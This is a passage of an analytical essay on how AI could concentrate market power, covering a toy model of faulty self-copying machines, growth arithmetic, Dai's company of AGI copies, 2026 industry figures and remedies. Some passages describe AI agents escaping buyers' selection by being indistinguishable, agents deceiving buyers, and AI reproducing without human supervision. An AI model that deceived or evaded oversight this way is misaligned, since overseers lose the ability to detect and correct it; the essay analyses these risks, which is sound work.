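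This is because a small fault is much harder to detect than a large one. Suppose the count that buyers see can be wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction, with large errors rarer than small ones (a triangular distribution). Buyers know something is wrong only if the count exceeds 1.1, and then they destroy all the copies.

| Machines built | Chance of detection | Surviving copies per machine |
|---|---|---|
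| 1 | 0% | 1 |
| 1.01 | 0.5% | 1.005 |
| 1.05 | 12.5% | 0.92 |

A machine that builds 5% too many dies out, but one that builds 1% too many doubles its numbers about every 140 generations. Unlike aggressors, machines that build 1% too many keep their advantage as they become common, as long as buyers cannot tell them apart from the rest.

The proof depends on very large errors being very rare. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would detect the 1% fault 5% of the time, and destroying the copies would be enough to eliminate it. Buyers in the model also judge a machine by a single count. If they could average the counts of a hundred related machines, the typical error would fall from about 0.04 to 0.004, and they would usually detect a 1% fault. The final outcome is also strange. Machines and electricity are free and no firm makes a profit, so the owners gain nothing by keeping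 the machines running, and the people going without goods own the electricity.

The model still shows a weakness in using markets to choose among AI systems. Buyers can reject a trait only if they can see it, so a restrained agent gets no credit for its restraint when buyers can't tell it from an unrestrained one. The faulty machines in the model do not lie or threaten anyone, and an agent that also deceived its buyers would be harder to detect.

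*The Selfish Machine*, a paper on evolution and AI, is more optimistic. It argues that people choose which AI systems to keep and, as with domestic animals, can choose docile, obedient ones, so even a ruthless market may not favour selfish AI. It agrees with Hendrycks that AI systems that reproduced without human supervision could be very dangerous. The argument is reassuring for owners, who can see whether an agent obeys them. It is less reassuring for their suppliers and competitors, because an agent can obey its owner and still treat them ruthlessly.

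## From winning to lasting concentration

A firm can win its market and still own a tiny part of the economy. To own a large part, it has to grow faster than everyone else for a long time. Suppose that a company or an AI system owns 1% of the world's wealth. If its wealth grows by 50% a year and everyone else's grows by 5%, it owns half of the total after t years, where

1 × 1.5ᵗ = 99 × 1.05ᵗ

This gives t = ln 99 ÷ ln(1.5 ÷ 1.05), or about 13 years. After another 13 years it owns 99%. With a smaller advantage, it needs much longer:

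| Its growth per year (everyone else: 5%) | Years from 1% to half |
|---|---|
| 7% | 244 |
| 10% | 99 |
| 20% | 34 |
| 50% | 13 |

Now suppose it steals as much as it already owns. Its share doubles to 2%, but stays there if it then grows at 5% like everyone else. Even if it grew at 50%, the theft would let it own half the world's wealth only about two years sooner. Repeated cheating could do more. If it gained an extra 2% of its wealth every year by fraud, and nobody stopped it, it would own half in about two centuries. So ruthlessness produces extreme concentration only if it raises growth by a lot for many years, or removes the rivals who would otherwise grow too.

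This can happen without other people becoming poorer. In the 13-year case, everyone else's wealth nearly doubles while their share falls from 99% to half. Hadshar calls this "outgrowing the world" and thinks a developer with a monopoly on advanced AI might do it, though she considers this speculative. Very few large organisations have grown at anything like 50% a year for long, partly because they become harder to run and use up their best opportunities. AI might weaken these limits without making anyone more ruthless.

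### Companies made of copies

Many industries have economies of scale, meaning that costs per unit fall as an organisation grows, but companies still stop growing at some point. Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, attributes this to the cost of getting people with different aims to work together. Staff keep information from their managers, managers spend money on monitoring, and these costs rise faster than the number of people.

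Suppose each worker produces 100 units of output, and friction between every pair of workers reduces the firm's output by 1 unit. The hundredth worker adds 99 pairs, so a firm of about 100 people gains nothing by hiring more. If AI cut the friction to 0.01 units per pair, the firm could profitably grow to about 10,000 workers.

Dai imagines a company in which every worker is an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. If all of them served the same chief executive, they could ask each other for the truth. Dai expects this to remove almost all the friction inside the company, and sees no efficiency reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't run the entire economy.

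Monopolies in different industries would also gain by merging, because they could stop overcharging each other. Suppose that in the example market, where each unit costs 10 to make, one manufacturer supplies one shop and each sets its price to maximise its own profit. The manufacturer charges the shop 55, and the shop charges its customers 77.50. If the two merge, they charge what a single monopolist would:

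| | Separate | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| Price to customers | 77.50 | 55 |
| Units sold | 22.5 | 45 |
| Combined profit | 1,519 | 2,025 |

The merger helps the owners and the customers, so a conglomerate could grow this way without deceiving or harming anyone. Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which firms can combine or split up their abilities. As organising becomes cheaper, the economy shifts suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate in many industries. They also suggest that AI agents will produce data as they work, and that a firm can use this data to improve all its agents at once. Such a firm's costs would fall as it produced more.

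*Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives a reason to expect the opposite. AI also makes it cheaper for firms to deal with each other, because it can draft contracts, analyse markets and coordinate suppliers. The economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because such dealings are costly, so if that cost falls faster than the cost of running an organisation, firms should shrink. But drafting contracts with AI doesn't remove conflicts between companies' aims, and Dai's argument is strongest where those conflicts are the main obstacle.

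Rohin Shah raised a different objection in the comments on Dai's post. In Shah's experience, large companies struggled more because their plans were too big for staff to understand than because staff disagreed with them. Shah argued that copies with identical aims would still have to pass on what they knew. Dai answered that each division could run like a separate company, with a chief executive who stepped in only when coordination was worthwhile. Shah worried that a division might then become a monopoly in its area, and the company would have nobody to replace it with if it became inefficient. Shah came to agree that conflicting aims cause most of the trouble. Dai remained a little unsure, because the economist Robin Hanson had said that people who share all their values can still coordinate badly.

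They also disagreed about competition law. Shah expected it to keep stopping companies from becoming too powerful. Dai thought it might allow monopolies in different industries to merge, since such a merger need not reduce competition in any of them. Neither was confident about the legal details. Dai also expected countries that centralised their economies under one AGI to outgrow the rest and put pressure on them to follow. Shah replied that a country with a slower economy doesn't disappear, so competition between countries may not select for efficiency in the way competition between firms does. Dai acknowledged that many intellectuals had once predicted on theoretical grounds that central planning would beat markets.

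A company of copies also needs those copies to share an aim. If each copy wants the highest profit for its own division, they may cheat each other just as two managers would. Agents that were ruthless towards everyone would therefore bring back the internal conflict that limits human firms. The firm could grow if its agents were instead loyal to one owner, even if that owner was dishonest.

### The cost of a leading model

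A developer pays once to train a model and then relatively little each time someone uses it. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) concluded that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can serve it more cheaply than several. They expected strong competition, however, among developers of less capable models.

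In the example market, fixed costs limit the number of firms. With n ordinary firms, each earns 8,100 ÷ (n + 1)² before fixed costs. The market can support eight firms if each has a fixed cost of 100, four if it is 300, and two if it is 900. At 1,000, a second firm would lose money, so the market becomes a monopoly even if no firm tries to drive out another.

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, cite an estimate that spending on computing for leading models has roughly tripled each year. If the market for these models stayed the same size, it would soon have room for very few developers, but it is growing too. In the example, if the fixed cost triples from 100 to 300 and the number of customers also triples, there is still room for eight firms. Korinek and Vipra say it is unclear whether costs or expected profits will rise faster.

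The market changed a good deal between the two papers. In September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was clearly ahead. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4, and xAI had reached the top three only 17 months after its founding. High costs had kept out only people without a lot of money. A leading developer also has to keep paying for new models, because its current one soon goes out of date.

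Korinek and Vipra still see a risk that the market will tip towards one or a few firms, as the markets for many online platforms did. Those markets also began with rapid entry and fierce competition, often for years, until most firms could no longer afford their losses and the survivors earned monopoly profits. But network effects, which make a service more valuable as more people join it, are much weaker for language models than for social networks. That makes tipping less likely, although economies of scale could still cause it.

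### Owning the machines

If AI does most of the work, income will move from workers to the owners of capital, such as data centres, factories and shares in companies. How far this concentrates income depends on who owns the capital. The table shows the share of total income that goes to the best-paid tenth of people, assuming they earn 30% of all wages.

| | Wages are 60% of income | Wages are 10% of income |
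|---|---|---|
| They own 70% of capital | 46% | 66% |
| Everyone owns an equal amount of capital | 22% | 12% |

Automation makes incomes much less equal in the first row and more equal in the second. A company that takes over many industries can also have either effect, depending on who owns it. If millions of people own equal shares in it, it can dominate sales without concentrating wealth. Its managers could still hold a lot of power, because millions of small shareholders seldom act together.

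Carvalho (2025) argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that once owners no longer need workers, elites would have less reason to support public education or to accept measures such as a universal basic income. He presents this as an unlikely but catastrophic outcome, and thinks total output might even shrink.

The wealth gap between owners could also grow because some have better AI agents managing their money. If one investor earns 12% a year and another earns 8%, the first has about twice as much after 20 years and six times as much after 50, assuming they started with the same amount and spent nothing. Luck could have a similar effect. Suppose sixteen investors start with equal amounts and identical agents, and each year each has an even chance of doubling their money and otherwise keeps what they have. If the results match those odds exactly, after four years one investor will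 own about 20% of the total, up from 6%.

Several forces work against lasting concentration. As money flows into the most profitable investments, their returns fall, and a very large fund has to accept worse investments. Investors with weaker agents can buy shares in the companies that do best, provided those companies sell shares. Newcomers also take part of the gains from growth. Landowners held much of Europe's wealth before the Industrial Revolution, but many of the new fortunes went to people who built factories. If existing owners get 90% of the growth that their wealth makes possible and newcomers get the rest, the existing owners' share falls from 100% to 95% after the economy doubles once, and to about 60% after ten doublings.

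### What ruthlessness could add

A growth advantage usually ends when rivals copy whatever caused it. Suppose a firm with 1% of the world's wealth grows at 50% a year for three years while everyone else grows at 5%, and then slows to 5% itself. It ends with about 3%. If it can keep its rivals from copying it for ten years, it ends with 26%. Ruthlessness could matter most here, because a firm might lengthen its lead by cutting rivals off from chips or data, stealing their research, or using predation. A scrupulous firm might also use the methods that are legal, but it would refuse those that require deceit or theft.

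A firm can also make it expensive for customers to leave. Suppose changing AI suppliers costs a company $300 and a better model would save it $20 a month. It would need 15 months to recover that cost, so it may reasonably stay with its old supplier if it expects an even better model by then. Frequent improvements therefore help customers only if switching is cheap. A ruthless supplier could promise before the sale that leaving will be easy and then make it difficult.

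The most lasting advantage may come from influence over the rules. Carvalho imagines governments so eager for growth that they give AI companies a separate legal regime, which helps the companies buy up other industries, such as energy and logistics. He calls the result an "AI black hole". In this scenario, the companies become partnerships with the state as security concerns grow, and they can harm a disfavoured firm or an entire country by denying it access to their systems. Hadshar adds that if AI companies paid most taxes, governments would have less financial reason to look after their citizens.

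A company needs to be large before a threat to withdraw its services worries a government, so this kind of political influence may protect a lead more than it creates one. Companies can exert it without bribery or lies, for example by lobbying openly for safety rules that they sincerely support and that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. It would be hard to tell from the outcome whether such a company was ruthless.

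### The AI industry in 2026

The AI industry has three main layers: companies that supply chips and computing, developers that build models, and firms that use them. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026), a policy brief from an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, finds much more competition among developers than among their suppliers.

The number of language model developers rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, and the number of models in use rose from 22 to 453. The OECD also counts the developers that offer the best available performance at some price. Their number rose from two to eight in the three years to 2026, but a developer usually kept its place for only a few months. Epoch AI counted 17 changes in the overall capability lead between February 2024 and June 2026, or about one every seven weeks.

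The lead has kept changing since then. On 7 September, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied at 53 points, according to *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. By the end of the month, its page *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* (2026) showed another Anthropic model leading with 58. A new leading model therefore often comes from a company that was already among the leaders. If two firms alternated in the lead and split all sales equally, the concentration index would still be 5,000.

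Models that anyone can download are some way behind. SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026) reports Xiaomi's claim that its new model scores 46.3 on the same index, slightly ahead of two other open models. That is almost 12 points below Opus 5.5. The gap in points doesn't show how many months behind open models are, but earlier ones caught up fairly quickly. Korinek and Vipra found that several had passed the original GPT-4 within 20 months of its release.

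Prices have also fallen. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models dropped by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, roughly halving every year. Customers may still pay more in total, because AI agents use far more tokens than chatbots. If the price per token falls by 80% and a task uses ten times as many tokens, the task costs twice as much.

AI companies' revenues have grown large despite low prices. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $3 billion for the whole generative AI market in 2023. Axios, citing unnamed sources in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026), reports that OpenAI's sales alone were close to $70 billion a year. Reuters, in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026), gives a similar figure for Anthropic. OpenAI's figure is about 0.07% of a world economy of $100 trillion. If it tripled every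 year, it would pass 1% in under three years. However, a company's sales overstate its share of the economy because they include what it pays its suppliers.

Those suppliers operate in much more concentrated markets. Nvidia had about 90% of the market for graphics processors, the main chips for AI, in 2023, according to research cited by the OECD. Its share alone would put the concentration index above 8,000. Three companies had 74% of the market for cloud computing, which is computing power rented to customers. Both figures are old, but Nvidia has kept growing. Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (August 2026) attributes $89 billion of that revenue to data centres. Nvidia therefore took in more from data centres in one quarter than OpenAI was earning in a year.

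The OECD reports that the five largest US technology companies spent $400 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025, with $660 billion forecast for 2026. Tom's Hardware, in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, gives a higher figure for only four companies. Few newcomers could match such spending. They can rent computing from these companies instead, but they would then depend on suppliers that may also be their competitors.

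The OECD attributes concentration in chips and cloud services mostly to high fixed costs, economies of scale, early starts and long development times, none of which requires deceit. But it warns that companies that own several layers of the supply chain could favour their own products or give rivals worse access. A ruthless company would have more ways to use such a position, but it would first have to build the chips or data centres.

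There is less evidence about the firms that use AI. The OECD's *Artificial intelligence and competitive dynamics in downstream markets* (2025) finds that AI's effect on competition is "highly context-dependent" and varies with firms' size and access to data and models. A small firm that can rent a good agent may catch up with a larger rival, but the rival may get more out of the same agent if it has years of private data.

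### What a changing lead shows

The changes in the lead are good evidence that no developer had an unbeatable advantage between 2024 and 2026. At each point, some developer presumably had the best model, the most users or the fewest scruples, but this didn't keep the others behind. The changes are weaker evidence about the future. If there were a 3% chance each month that some developer would pull permanently ahead, the chance that none would do so would be 43% over 28 months, but only about 3% over ten years.

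A short lead could also become more valuable if AI speeds up its own development. Suppose a developer is always eight weeks ahead of its rival. If models double in ability every 16 weeks, the leader's model is about 1.4 times as capable as the rival's. If they double every two weeks, it is 16 times as capable. Hadshar worries that the first developer to automate AI research could entrench itself this way. She also lists reasons it might not, such as progress that soon slows down or a shift away from expensive training, which would let more companies compete.

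A developer might also have a lead that doesn't show up in the public ranking, because it keeps its best model for its own research or for trading and sells a weaker one. Outsiders would then see close competition while the company grew faster than its rivals. Its revenue and computing purchases would be better signs of this lead than its rank.

### Remedies

No single remedy would prevent every kind of concentration, because each arises differently. The OECD favours easier access to data and computing, systems that work together, and close attention to acquisitions and partnerships. Vipra and Korinek would also regulate the most advanced developers like public utilities. Hadshar wants wider access to the best AI, more openness about what models can do, and agents trained to obey the law.

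| Remedy | What it would block | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Merger control | Growth by buying rivals or firms in other industries | A firm can still grow by itself |
| Equal access and easy switching | Exclusion and lock-in | Training costs stay high |
| Utility regulation | High prices from a natural monopoly | One firm still supplies everyone |
| Open models | Dependence on a few developers | Criminals can use them too |
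| Broad ownership | Income moving from workers to a few owners | Managers may keep control |
| Disclosure and limits on lobbying | Private influence over the rules | Officials have to enforce them |

Breaking up a company helps only if the market has room for several. In the example market with a fixed cost of 1,000, a monopolist makes 1,025 after paying it. If a regulator split the firm in two, each half would earn 900 before the fixed cost and lose 100 after it. Capping the price would work better. At a price of about 23, the monopolist would sell 77 units and just cover its costs, and customers would pay less than half of the 55 it would otherwise charge. But the regulator would need to know the firm's costs, which a deceptive firm would exaggerate.

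Merger control could stop a conglomerate from forming by acquisition, but competition law would probably have to change to cover the mergers Dai describes. Such a change would have a drawback, because some of those mergers would lower prices. It would also do little about a company that entered new industries by copying its own agents.

Taxes could in principle cancel a growth advantage. If one owner's wealth grows 50% a year while other people's grows 5%, a government would have to take 30% of the owner's wealth every year to keep its share from rising, since 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05. That would probably drive the owner abroad or stop it from investing. Broad ownership could let a company grow while spreading the proceeds. If a public fund held 80% of a company that came to own half the world's wealth, the other shareholders would own 10% of the world's wealth.

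Buying those shares early would be much cheaper. When the company has 1% of the world's wealth, 80% of its assets are worth 0.8% of that wealth, and 13 years later they are worth 40% of it. Investors who expected this growth would demand a higher price, but a government could also ask for shares in return for land, electricity or research money. The public would then depend on whoever ran the fund, who could use its shareholder votes for political ends.

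Governments also have to decide when to act. The OECD warns that early rules may slow innovation and that late ones may come after a few companies have become too entrenched. If competition turns out to last, a government can relax rules that make switching easier, but it would struggle to reverse a break-up and could not withdraw an open model that people have already downloaded.

More competition could also make AI less safe. Vipra and Korinek note that rivals may release products too early and spend less on safety research, while a dominant developer would bear more of the harm it caused. Hadshar accepts that a single developer would face less competitive pressure, but warns that a race to become that developer could make companies take more risks. She adds that government oversight can make it easier for officials to seize power. Carlsmith raised the same danger about any authority strong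 enough to restrain competition.
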